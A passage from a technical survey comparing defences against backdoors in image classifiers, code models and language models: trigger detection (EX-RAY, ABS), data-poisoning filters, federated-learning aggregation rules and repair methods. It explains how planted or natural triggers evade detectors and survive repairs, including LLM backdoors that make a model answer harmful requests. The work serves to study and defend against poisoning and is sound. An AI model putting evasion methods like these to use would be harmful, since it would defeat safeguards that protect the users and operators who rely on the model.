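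The search can find different masks that have the same effect, so EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other. If the exchanges still produce the intended labels more than 80% of the time in all four tests, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies a model as clean if all of the model's triggers are natural.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by suppressing features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. In one clean model, the trigger resembled the target's central symbol, but masks fitted in only one direction shared just one feature, while masks fitted in both directions overlapped heavily. Measuring the distance between the model's internal representations of triggered and target pictures isn't reliable either. Liu and colleagues found a distance of 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74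 for a natural one, although the natural trigger should have been closer.

### What EX-RAY gains and loses

The table shows how many models ABS flagged before and after EX-RAY discarded the triggers it considered natural.

| Models and planted trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
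| TrojAI round 2, colour filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% |
| TrojAI round 3, colour filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| TrojAI round 4, colour filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
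| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 71% → 100% |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but also up to 30% of the correct detections. Most of the models are clean, which inflates the accuracy figures. Calling every model clean would give an accuracy of 67% in rounds 2 and 3, and 78% for the polygons in round 4. ABS alone was less accurate than this baseline in four of the six TrojAI rows, while ABS with EX-RAY beat the baseline in all six.

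The remaining false alarms matter if few models are backdoored. Suppose ten models in 1,000 have a planted backdoor and the detector with EX-RAY performs as it did on the round 2 polygons. It would catch about seven of them and flag 34 clean models. Without EX-RAY, it would catch nine and flag about 390 clean ones.

Liu and colleagues also combined EX-RAY with Neural Cleanse. Alone, Neural Cleanse flagged 332 clean models and 180 backdoored ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 73, but it also reduced the number of backdoored models caught to 127. EX-RAY can only discard triggers, so it can't recover a backdoor that the first scanner missed.

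The gains also held on test models whose status the competition organisers kept secret. ABS alone gave a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 74%, 82% and 55% of the time in rounds 2, 3 and 4. Adding EX-RAY raised this to about 90% in each round.

EX-RAY's assumption suits triggers made from ordinary objects. In one attack on CIFAR-10 models, a car and an aeroplane in the same picture triggered the label "bird". ABS flagged all five backdoored models, but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four without missing any of the five backdoored models, because wheels aren't a feature of birds. For triggers that imitate reflections in a window, EX-RAY reduced false alarms from 17 to three and again caught all five backdoored models. In the same test, ABS also found a natural trigger for "deer" that resembled antlers, a result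 EX-RAY should discard.

An attacker who poisons a model with antlers as the trigger for "deer" would benefit from the same rule. Antlers distinguish deer from other animals, so EX-RAY should classify the trigger as natural even though poisoning has strengthened it. Liu and colleagues found a similar case by accident, in which a planted red polygon went undetected because one of the main differences between the victim and target classes was a red border instead of a white one. Bad-PFL might evade detection for the same reason, if its noise really contains target-class features.

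An attacker can also create the resemblance through training. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to represent pictures containing a fixed 8 × 8 patch similarly to clean pictures of the target class. SPA works the same way. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, the patch had an ASR of 97% and clean accuracy was 82%, down from 89% at the weakest setting. EX-RAY still flagged this model, but it also flagged 65% of clean models.

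EX-RAY can raise a false alarm when two classes are very similar. A small, arbitrary change may then be enough to make the model classify one as the other. That change needn't resemble any feature that distinguishes the classes, so EX-RAY may treat it as a planted trigger.

### Natural vulnerabilities in the TrojAI findings

Whether ABS made a mistake when it found the antlers depends on what the defender wants to know. Liu and colleagues count it as a false alarm because nobody attacked the model, and they argue that the model's maker shouldn't be blamed. Tao and colleagues would count it as a success because they were looking for weaknesses that someone could exploit.

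In the final TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues write that natural vulnerabilities blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. They also found that some detection methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. A useful scanner could therefore report the weakness, and an investigation of the model's history could look into who caused it.

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. But its search also finds natural triggers, so false alarms are hard to avoid. From round 3 on, the organisers trained models to resist adversarial perturbations, which helped only partly. Liu and colleagues found that ABS then flagged a smaller share of clean models, but still flagged many when they allowed large triggers.

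Weight analysis, the programme's other main approach, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model on any inputs. It works best with a reference set of other models. In principle, natural backdoors should interfere with it less. If both the clean and the poisoned reference models contain them, a detector trained on the two groups should not learn to treat them as a sign of poisoning. But a target-class trigger may need so little poisoning that the parameters barely change. Reese and colleagues also found that the method is much less effective on large models, where the signs of a backdoor are statistically insignificant.

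Combining detectors did not reliably help. In one set of experiments, the error score of the best single detectors changed by an average of 13% between the competition's test models and a set the teams had never seen. For one type of combined detector, it changed by 60%. The individual detectors' scores were strongly correlated, with an average correlation above 0.6, so the detectors may have made many of the same mistakes. If natural backdoors mislead all of them, a vote won't help. Another set of experiments combined detectors differently and improved detection, particularly when the detectors came from several teams.

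Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. That seems too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed output, because BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger, recovered that output from most models with writing-style triggers. Such a search has much less to find when the attacker wants a slanted answer about a politician, because the wording can change each time.

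### The backdoor is the strongest feature

A defender who has the training data can look for doctored examples instead of searching for a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues, who argued that triggers and features are indistinguishable without assumptions, base their own defence on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Strength is again the improvement from one more example with the feature. If $\phi_p$ is the trigger and $p$ is the number of training examples that contain it, they assume that

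$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p)\;\ge\;\delta+s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ found in $p$ examples. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the data used to train each test model, usually a half, and $\delta$ is a positive margin.

The defender can't measure the strength of an unknown feature directly, so the method first estimates how training examples affect one another. For each experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data. They then approximated the margin $f$ on an example $z$, for a model trained on subset $S'$, as a sum:

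$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')]\;\approx\;\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training example $i$ improves the model's performance on $z$. Doctored pictures should have large weights for one another, because training on one teaches the model to respond to the trigger in the others.

The next step is to find a group of examples with unusually strong mutual support. If $W$ contains all the weights and $v$ marks the $p$ members of a group among $n$ examples, the method maximises

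$$v^\top\Big(W-\mathrm{diag}\big(\tfrac{p}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top W\big)\Big)v$$

The first part adds up the support within the group, and the second subtracts the support a random group of the same size would provide. An exact search is too slow, and the defender doesn't know $p$. The algorithm therefore tries several sizes, starts from 1,000 random groups for each, and keeps swapping a member for a non-member as long as the total improves. Examples that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender removes those with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

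Khaddaj and colleagues tested this in eight settings on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the training pictures doctored. The doctored pictures had wrong labels in four settings and correct labels in the other four. In two of the correct-label settings, the attacker also added adversarial noise. The table gives the accuracy on triggered pictures, so a higher number means a better defence.

| Doctored pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
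|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 11–50% | 13–78% | 85–86% | 83–85% |
| Correct labels, with noise | 42–76% | 85–86% | 86% | 84–85% |
| Correct labels, without noise | 52–72% | 72–83% | 71–82% | 84–85% |

The new strongest-feature defence worked in all eight settings, but an earlier defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of them. The earlier defence also reduced clean accuracy by less than one point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new one. It assumes that doctored examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. The new defence's advantage appears in the last row, where the attacker kept the labels correct and added no noise.

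The assumption itself failed in one setting where 5% of the pictures were doctored and given wrong labels. Each test model saw about 1,250 doctored pictures, which established the backdoor so well that one more made almost no difference, so its measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues checked estimated strength against the true list of doctored pictures, a doctored picture ranked above a clean one only 61% of the time. Training the test models on 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99%.

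A real defender wouldn't have that list and couldn't check the assumption in the same way. Trying several subset sizes might help, but each size would require many more models.

The assumption may fail for a different reason with target-class triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a model trained without doctored pictures should respond poorly to the trigger, so the doctored ones must cause a large improvement. Suppose 500 doctored pictures raise the average margin on triggered inputs from −5 to 5, an average of 0.02 each. If clean pictures of deer have already raised the margin for antlers to 4, the same 500 pictures add only 0.002 each to bring it to 5. Their effect may then be weaker than that of many harmless features.

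Hats on cats should be easier to detect, since the clean data provides little support for the link. The experiments didn't test this, because they used only CIFAR-10 and the hats were in ImageNet.

The defence also removes clean data by design. In most settings, Khaddaj and colleagues discarded the 10% of examples with the highest scores, or 5,000 pictures. When 1.5% of the data was doctored, at most 750 of the discarded pictures were doctored, so at least 85% were clean. This is acceptable if the new model remains accurate, but a high score is poor evidence that any single picture was doctored. The method would discard 5,000 pictures even if the whole data set were clean.

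### Triggered inputs form a separate group

Activation clustering and similar defences rely on triggered inputs looking different from clean ones inside the model. Chen and colleagues compared planted and natural triggers in CodeBERT, a language model for program code, using its internal representations of 1,000 code samples. Samples with planted triggers gradually separated from the clean ones and formed clear clusters in the deeper layers, while those with natural triggers never did.

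Natural triggers in code can also be ordinary words. In one search for code that reads login details from a file, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure result from sixth place to second. "Filename" appears in 3.7% of the samples in the Python collection that Chen and colleagues used, so a filter that rejected every input containing it would reject a lot of harmless code.

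Trigger inversion doesn't need poisoned samples to form a separate cluster. Chen and colleagues use an existing inversion tool, EliBadCode, which limits the search to words that are valid names in the programming language and then improves the trigger one word at a time. The usual test for a backdoor is whether one label is much easier to reach than the others, but this doesn't suit a model that classifies code only as defective or safe, because two labels are too few to identify an outlier.

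The strength of the triggers also varied widely. In defect detection, they changed 62% of the predictions for one label and 74% for the other in UniXcoder, another code model. In code summarisation and repair, the attack success rate was below 10% in 28 of 32 combinations of model and target. A scanner that reported all of these triggers as backdoors would include many that rarely work.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced ScanNBT, a detector intended to find a wider range of natural triggers. They measured variety by dividing the number of different words in the triggers by the total number of words, and ScanNBT scored much higher than EliBadCode. When they counted pairs of neighbouring words instead, ScanNBT scored close to 1, which means it hardly ever repeated a pair. The triggers it found were about as effective as EliBadCode's.

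Finding a wider range of triggers is useful to someone who wants to repair a model, since fixing one weakness may leave others in place. But the measure doesn't show how many natural backdoors ScanNBT misses, because nobody has a complete list of them. Finding more triggers also doesn't show whether someone planted them, which would require a further test such as EX-RAY's.

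## Which defences block or remove natural triggers

Detecting a backdoor doesn't make a model safe to use. Someone still has to keep the backdoor out during training or remove it afterwards, without ruining the model's accuracy. Comparisons of defences should therefore include both the attack success rate (ASR) that remains and how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

Fan and colleagues tested Bad-PFL, whose trigger is meant to imitate features of the target class, against defences of both kinds on CIFAR-10. With no defence, its attack success rate was 82.2% under FedBN and 98.0% under FedRep, and clean accuracy was just over 80% under both.

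### Combining clients' updates

A server can replace the average of the clients' parameters with their median. In a round with ten clients, each parameter $k$ of the new global model becomes

$$\theta_g[k]=\mathrm{median}\{\theta_1[k],\dots,\theta_{10}[k]\}$$

Suppose nine clients send 0 for a parameter and the tenth sends 0.5. The average is 0.05, but the median is 0, so the tenth client has no effect. Using the median helps if the tenth client is an attacker, but if it is the only client with many pictures of frogs, the model loses what that client learned about frogs.

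Median aggregation reduced Bad-PFL's ASR to 50.5% under FedBN and 77.2% under FedRep, and clean accuracy dropped by 6 and 10 points, respectively. Fan and colleagues rate it the best of the four aggregation rules they tried and say it stops most attacks. Under FedBN, however, it did little to stop some artificial triggers. Neurotoxin's ASR fell only from 59% to 54%, and PGD-Backdoor's rose from 55% to 64%, so both were higher than Bad-PFL's.

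Bad-PFL lost 32 points under FedBN, more than any of the other six attacks. This is surprising because its trigger supposedly relies on features in clean data, which honest clients should keep teaching the model. Poisoned updates probably contribute a good deal to the attack under FedBN. But accuracy also fell, which shows that the median changed what the model learned from honest clients, and that may have weakened the trigger too.

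In sign-based aggregation, the server averages the clients' changes and keeps only the direction:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g+0.01\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average change. Each parameter moves by 0.01, however large a change the attacker sends. A parameter that needs a correction of 0.0001 also moves by 0.01, so the model keeps overshooting. Bad-PFL's ASR fell to 24% under FedBN and 20% under FedRep, but clean accuracy collapsed to 31% and 34%. A model that gets two thirds of its ordinary pictures wrong may give some triggered ones the target label by accident, so even the remaining 20% is hard to interpret. The researchers report only one step size, and a smaller one might do less damage.

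The other two rules hardly affected Bad-PFL. ClipAvg limits the size of each parameter to 1, which is far above the typical size in such networks, and left the ASR at 83% and 97%. Multi-Krum scores each client by its distance from the others and averages only five of the ten. It left the ASR at 80% and 96% and lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Multi-Krum normally keeps the clients closest to the rest, but according to the paper's appendix, the server kept the five with the highest distance scores. Unless that is a writing error, the server kept the outliers, and the test is weak evidence about Multi-Krum.

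These results may vary a lot between training runs, so small differences between them may not mean much. PGD-Backdoor's ASR under FedBN rose from 55% to 94% with ClipAvg, even though ClipAvg's limit seldom applies and shouldn't change the outcome that much.

A fifth defence, MAD, combines several measures of distance to identify malicious clients. Under FedRep, it left Bad-PFL's ASR at 91% and reduced accuracy by 6 points.

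### Repairing a finished model

A client can also try to repair its personal model after federated training. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the model on clean pictures and to match the attention maps of a teacher, usually a copy of the same model after some fine-tuning on clean pictures. These maps record where in a picture each layer is most active. If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to a yellow square, matching the teacher's maps should weaken the repaired model's response too.

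NAD's teacher is a poor example for removing a target-class trigger because it also relies on antlers to recognise deer. The clean data contains deer, so NAD trains the model to keep the response that the trigger exploits. NAD lowered Bad-PFL's ASR to 76% under FedBN and 86% under FedRep, and reduced accuracy by 4 points in both cases.

I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning) doesn't need to know the trigger. It solves

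$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x+\delta;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

I-BAU's inner step searches for the single change $\delta$ that does the most damage across all the clean pictures. The outer step trains the model to give the correct labels despite that change. I-BAU left Bad-PFL's ASR at 75% under FedBN and 77% under FedRep. The FedRep result is the best trade-off in these tests, since ASR fell by 21 points and accuracy by only 0.7.

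Fan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fact that NAD, I-BAU and plain fine-tuning all train on natural data, which supports the backdoor. That may be why so much of it remains, but it doesn't explain why I-BAU removed far more under FedRep than 45 steps of plain fine-tuning, which removed only one point. I-BAU's training pictures contain noise and keep their correct labels, so they work against the kind of error that Bad-PFL causes. I-BAU may not have removed more because its single $\delta$ can't match noise that differs from picture to picture.

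BAERASER reconstructs the trigger, then trains the model to forget it. Simple-Tuning discards the client's classifier and trains a new one on local data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remained under FedRep after each defence. Perdoor and Iba are two further attacks that fit the trigger to each picture.

| Attack | Trigger differs for each picture? | After BAERASER | After a new classifier |
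|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-PFL | Yes | 91.5% | 88.8% |
| Perdoor | Yes | 84.1% | 63.2% |
| Iba | Yes | 79.0% | 49.3% |
| PFedBA | No | 31.9% | 42.4% |
| Neurotoxin | No | 13.1% | 19.8% |

BAERASER's results depend mainly on whether the trigger is the same for every picture, because a fixed trigger is easier to reconstruct. Its failure against Bad-PFL is therefore weak evidence that target-class features are hard to remove. Results with the new classifier differ much more clearly between Bad-PFL and the other two varying triggers, Perdoor and Iba, as one would expect if the model learns to link the trigger with the target class from clean pictures. But the researchers don't give starting ASRs under FedRep for Perdoor and Iba, so part of the gap may have existed before the repair.

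### Pruning and whole-picture triggers

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active and then fine-tunes the rest. Tao and colleagues found that it barely affects some natural backdoors, because these rely on neurons that the model also needs for clean images.

Planted triggers can resist the same methods. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to CIFAR-10 models and counted a backdoor as removed if its ASR fell to 5% or less. All three removed the BadNets backdoor, which is triggered by a small patch, in all 11 training runs. Against four other triggers, including one that imitates a reflection in a window, they succeeded in only one of 69 attempts.

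The four surviving triggers were a reflection, a pattern blended over the picture, and two that alter the picture's frequencies. The reflection is the closest of these to an ordinary-object trigger. But all four affect the whole picture, so how much of the picture they cover could matter more than how natural they look.

### Hardening and adversarial training

Tao and colleagues report better results from hardening, which retrains a model to correctly label pictures containing triggers found by a search. Hardening removed the natural backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. They suggest making it a routine part of training because natural backdoors are common.

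Hardening has to cover each form of trigger, because training against small patches alone left composite triggers fully effective. If a model's owner doesn't think of a certain form, hardening may leave triggers of that form working.

Adversarial training is more general. It solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(F(x+\delta;\theta),\,y)\Big]$$

which differs from I-BAU's objective only in the order of the average and the maximum. I-BAU looks for one change that harms all pictures, while adversarial training finds the worst change for each picture separately. No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

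Adversarial training is an obvious candidate against Bad-PFL. The two layers of noise in Bad-PFL's trigger together change a pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. If $\epsilon$, the largest change per pixel that the training covers, is 8 levels or more, the loss on a triggered picture can't exceed the worst-case loss that training reduces. A model that resisted all changes of this size would also resist Bad-PFL, whether the weakness Bad-PFL exploits came from poisoning or from clean data.

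Real models achieve this only in part, and adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy. In federated learning, compromised clients would also keep training the shared model in the opposite direction. Fan and colleagues didn't test this kind of adversarial training, so its effect on Bad-PFL's ASR and on accuracy in their setting is unknown. Kim and Madaan's result is mildly encouraging. They found that adversarial training resisted attacks from other clients much better when combined with personalisation, although those attackers hadn't poisoned the model.

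Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training had little effect on backdoors, whose triggers can be far more visible than adversarial noise. This is a strong objection to using adversarial training against hats, sunglasses and half an aeroplane, which all change pixels by more than a few brightness levels, but it doesn't apply to Bad-PFL, whose noise is nearly invisible.

### Two defences for federated training

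The defence in *BDpFL* was designed for personalised federated learning. Each client trains two models, one that it sends to the server and one that it keeps. Each learns from the correct labels and from the other's predictions. They also have to agree on heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that led to the label. For layer $l$, the disagreement between the heatmaps $H_l$ of the two models counts with a weight of $1/(1+\gamma l)$:

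$$\sum_l \frac{1}{1+\gamma l}\,\big\lVert H_l(\theta_1)-H_l(\theta_2)\big\rVert^2$$

With $\gamma=1$, the first layer has a weight of 1/2 and the fourth has a weight of 1/5. The weights favour the early layers because the paper assumes that backdoors pass mainly through the deeper ones. The heatmaps should help because they highlight the trigger in a backdoored model and the object in a clean one.

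With three attackers in every round, the defence reduced the ASRs of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 56–100% to 1–6%. The ASR of one of them, PFedBA, fell from 100% to 6.2%. Clean accuracy rose for all five. Without the heatmaps, the ASR of an attack that splits its trigger among clients was 14.7% instead of 2.5%, and accuracy was nearly 10 points lower.

None of the five triggers was natural. Most were grid patterns, and PFedBA's is an optimised block of pixels. The paper attributes the defence's success against PFedBA to differences that remain between the two models' heatmaps, but a trigger taken from the target class may not produce such differences. A clean model also uses antlers to recognise deer, so making the heatmaps agree would preserve the link between antlers and the deer class. Emphasising the early layers might also strengthen triggers made of fine textures, which Tao and colleagues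 consider a main source of natural backdoors.

FedBAP (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a defence for ordinary federated learning, trains clients to resist an imitation of the trigger. Each client searches for a mask covering the smallest area of the picture that can change the label, much as Neural Cleanse does. The server averages these masks and keeps every pixel with a value of at least 0.5. Each client then fills the resulting area with a pattern that changes the model's internal representation as much as possible, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. A scaling factor strengthens this training whenever its effect starts to fade.

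On CIFAR-10, FedBAP cut the average ASRs of the BadNets patch, an attack called LP and A3FL's optimised trigger from 91–100% to 1.6–2.4%, and clean accuracy rose by three to four points. Without the scaling, the patch's ASR stayed at 97%. The exact pattern made little difference, as a random pattern in the same area left an ASR of 2.3%, compared with 1.6% for the optimised one.

This suggests that FedBAP depends on finding the right part of the picture, which would be a problem with natural triggers. If each client's search found a different part, there might be no pixel with an average of at least 0.5, and the shared mask would then be empty. Bad-PFL's noise covers the whole picture, so there is no single part to find. Yan and colleagues didn't include either kind of natural-feature trigger in their main tests, and they leave personalised federated learning to future work.

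### Alternative triggers after a repair

Most tests of a repair use the trigger that the attacker planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this isn't enough, because other triggers can activate the same backdoor. They first measure how the planted trigger shifts the model's internal representation $\phi$:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{trig}-\mu_{clean}}{\lVert\mu_{trig}-\mu_{clean}\rVert}$$

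where $\mu_{trig}$ and $\mu_{clean}$ are the average representations of pictures with and without the trigger. They then compute a new change for each picture that makes the model predict the target label and also moves the representation in the direction $d$:

$$\max_{x'}\;-L(F(x'),\,y_t)+\beta\,\langle\phi(x'),\,d\rangle$$

Here $x'$ is the altered picture, in which no pixel may differ from the original by more than 32 brightness levels, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the direction.

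On CIFAR-10, NAD reduced the ASRs of four planted triggers to between 7% and 10%, but the alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 85% of pictures. BAN, a newer method that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, reduced the planted triggers' ASRs to between 8% and 21% but left those of the alternative triggers at 74% to 87%. Even after the model was trained to ignore the alternative triggers, they still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four attacks.

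Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives these repairs. But their main experiments don't rule out that the alternative triggers exploit a weakness that clean models also have. They ran the planted triggers on clean models, got attack success rates near chance, and concluded that those models had no backdoor region. Testing the alternative triggers would mean fitting such triggers to a clean model under the same limit of 32 levels, which is four times the largest change that Bad-PFL makes. Tao and colleagues found faint changes to the whole picture that worked on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models about 95% of the time.

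A trigger that moves the representation in the direction $d$ could be exploiting either a surviving backdoor or a natural one. The planted trigger makes the model predict the target label, so $d$ may largely be the direction in which any evidence for that label moves the representation. Even so, a low attack success rate (ASR) for one trigger is a poor guarantee of safety, because an attacker who can still get the target label from most pictures may not care which kind of backdoor is responsible.

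All four planted triggers in these experiments were artificial, and the alternative ones were computed noise.

### Dummy backdoors in language models

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) use the overlap between triggers as a defence. They plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then remove it, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. In their main experiments, the unknown backdoor makes a language model answer harmful requests that it should refuse.

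To check whether two backdoors have anything in common, they compare the average changes that the two triggers cause inside the model:

$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the model's internal activation at layer $\ell$ and $g(x,t)$ is the request with trigger $t$. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers point out that some of this may simply reflect similar answers, since both backdoors lead the model to comply.

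The defender first trains the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy word, then trains it to refuse such requests. If the defender's backdoor and the attacker's use the same internal mechanism to change refusal into compliance, the second round of training should disable it for both.

Iwahana and colleagues tested the method on three types of unknown trigger: a random string, a sentence structure and Shakespearean style, which is a natural trigger. They report that the method substantially reduced the attack success rate with little loss of general ability, and that it outperformed existing defences.

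The method doesn't require a description of the trigger, which helps when the trigger is a style, but the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. A defender who guards against harmful answers would not necessarily remove a backdoor that inserts advertising. The evaluation is also limited, because the researchers used 99 test requests and counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a successful attack.

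It isn't clear how the idea would apply to a target-class trigger in an image classifier. The dummy and the real trigger could share the mechanism the model uses to recognise deer, and disabling it might reduce accuracy on deer.

### Comparison with a never-poisoned model

A repair that lowers a backdoored model's accuracy might lower a clean model's just as much. To measure this, Xu and colleagues applied the same defence to a backdoored model and to a twin trained in the same way but with practically no poisoned pictures. The accuracy the twin loses is the part of the backdoored model's loss that has nothing to do with removing a backdoor.

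In their tests with the BadNets patch, I-BAU lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 3.9 points and the twin's by 5.7. Fine-tuning lowered them by 1.0 and 0.1 points, respectively. Accuracy losses from different papers are hard to compare because they also depend on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

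A repair can appear to improve a model if the original training was incomplete. In BackdoorBench, three of the 16 attacks, including warping and the input-aware trigger, use a training schedule that first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100. Training also stops at epoch 100, so the reduction never takes effect and the models are less accurate than they should be. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD then raise their accuracy by finishing the training. The three methods raised the accuracy of the warping attack's twin by an average of 1.8 points, but lowered it by 0.8 points when the researchers corrected the schedule.

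FedBAP and the defence in *BDpFL* both change how honest clients train, so they might have raised accuracy even without an attack. The same check, running them with honest clients only, would show how much of the higher accuracy comes from resisting the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues use the twin to measure accuracy, but claims about removal need one as well. For a target-class trigger, the planted effect that survives a defence $D$ is

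$$A\big(D(\theta_{pois})\big)-A\big(D(\theta_{twin})\big)$$

where $A$ is the ASR, with the trigger fitted to each model in the same way. I-BAU left Bad-PFL's ASR at 77% under FedRep. If a never-poisoned model had an ASR of 75% after the same treatment, I-BAU would have removed nearly everything that poisoning added, and the rest would be a natural backdoor. If that model's ASR were 15%, 62 points of the planted effect would have survived. The first case calls for hardening or adversarial training, and the second for a better way to remove poison.

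Xu and colleagues' procedure would exclude the first case, because they accept a twin only if the trigger's ASR on it is below 5%. This threshold makes sense for measuring accuracy with a trigger that has no effect on a clean model. With antlers, however, a high ASR in the twin is the effect that needs to be measured.

The twin should also contain no poisoned images. For practical reasons, most of Xu and colleagues' twins contained up to ten among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With the blended pattern, ten poisoned images raised the attack success rate to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% in models trained without the pattern.

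### Results by defence

The table lists the CIFAR-10 results that include both ASR and clean accuracy. Where a semicolon separates two figures, the first is for FedBN and the second for FedRep. The accuracy changes come only from attacked models, so they include any effect the defence would have on a clean model.

| Defence | Trigger tested | ASR before → after | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
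|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | 82% → 51%; 98% → 77% | −6.3; −10.1 |
| Sign-based updates | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | 82% → 24%; 98% → 20% | −49.3; −45.8 |
| ClipAvg | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | 82% → 83%; 98% → 97% | +1.8; +1.3 |
| Multi-Krum | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | 82% → 80%; 98% → 96% | −13.8; −9.9 |
| MAD | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | FedRep: 98% → 91% | −5.9 |
| NAD | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | 82% → 76%; 98% → 86% | −4.0; −4.0 |
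| I-BAU | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | 82% → 75%; 98% → 77% | −2.9; −0.7 |
| BAERASER | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | FedRep: 98% → 92% | −2.6 |
| New classifier | Target-class (Bad-PFL) | FedRep: 98% → 89% | +1.8 |
| BDpFL | Artificial, optimised block (PFedBA) | 100% → 6% | +0.3 |
| FedBAP | Artificial, small patch (BadNets) | 98% → 2% | +4.2 |
| FedBAP | Artificial, optimised (A3FL) | 100% → 2% | +3.1 |
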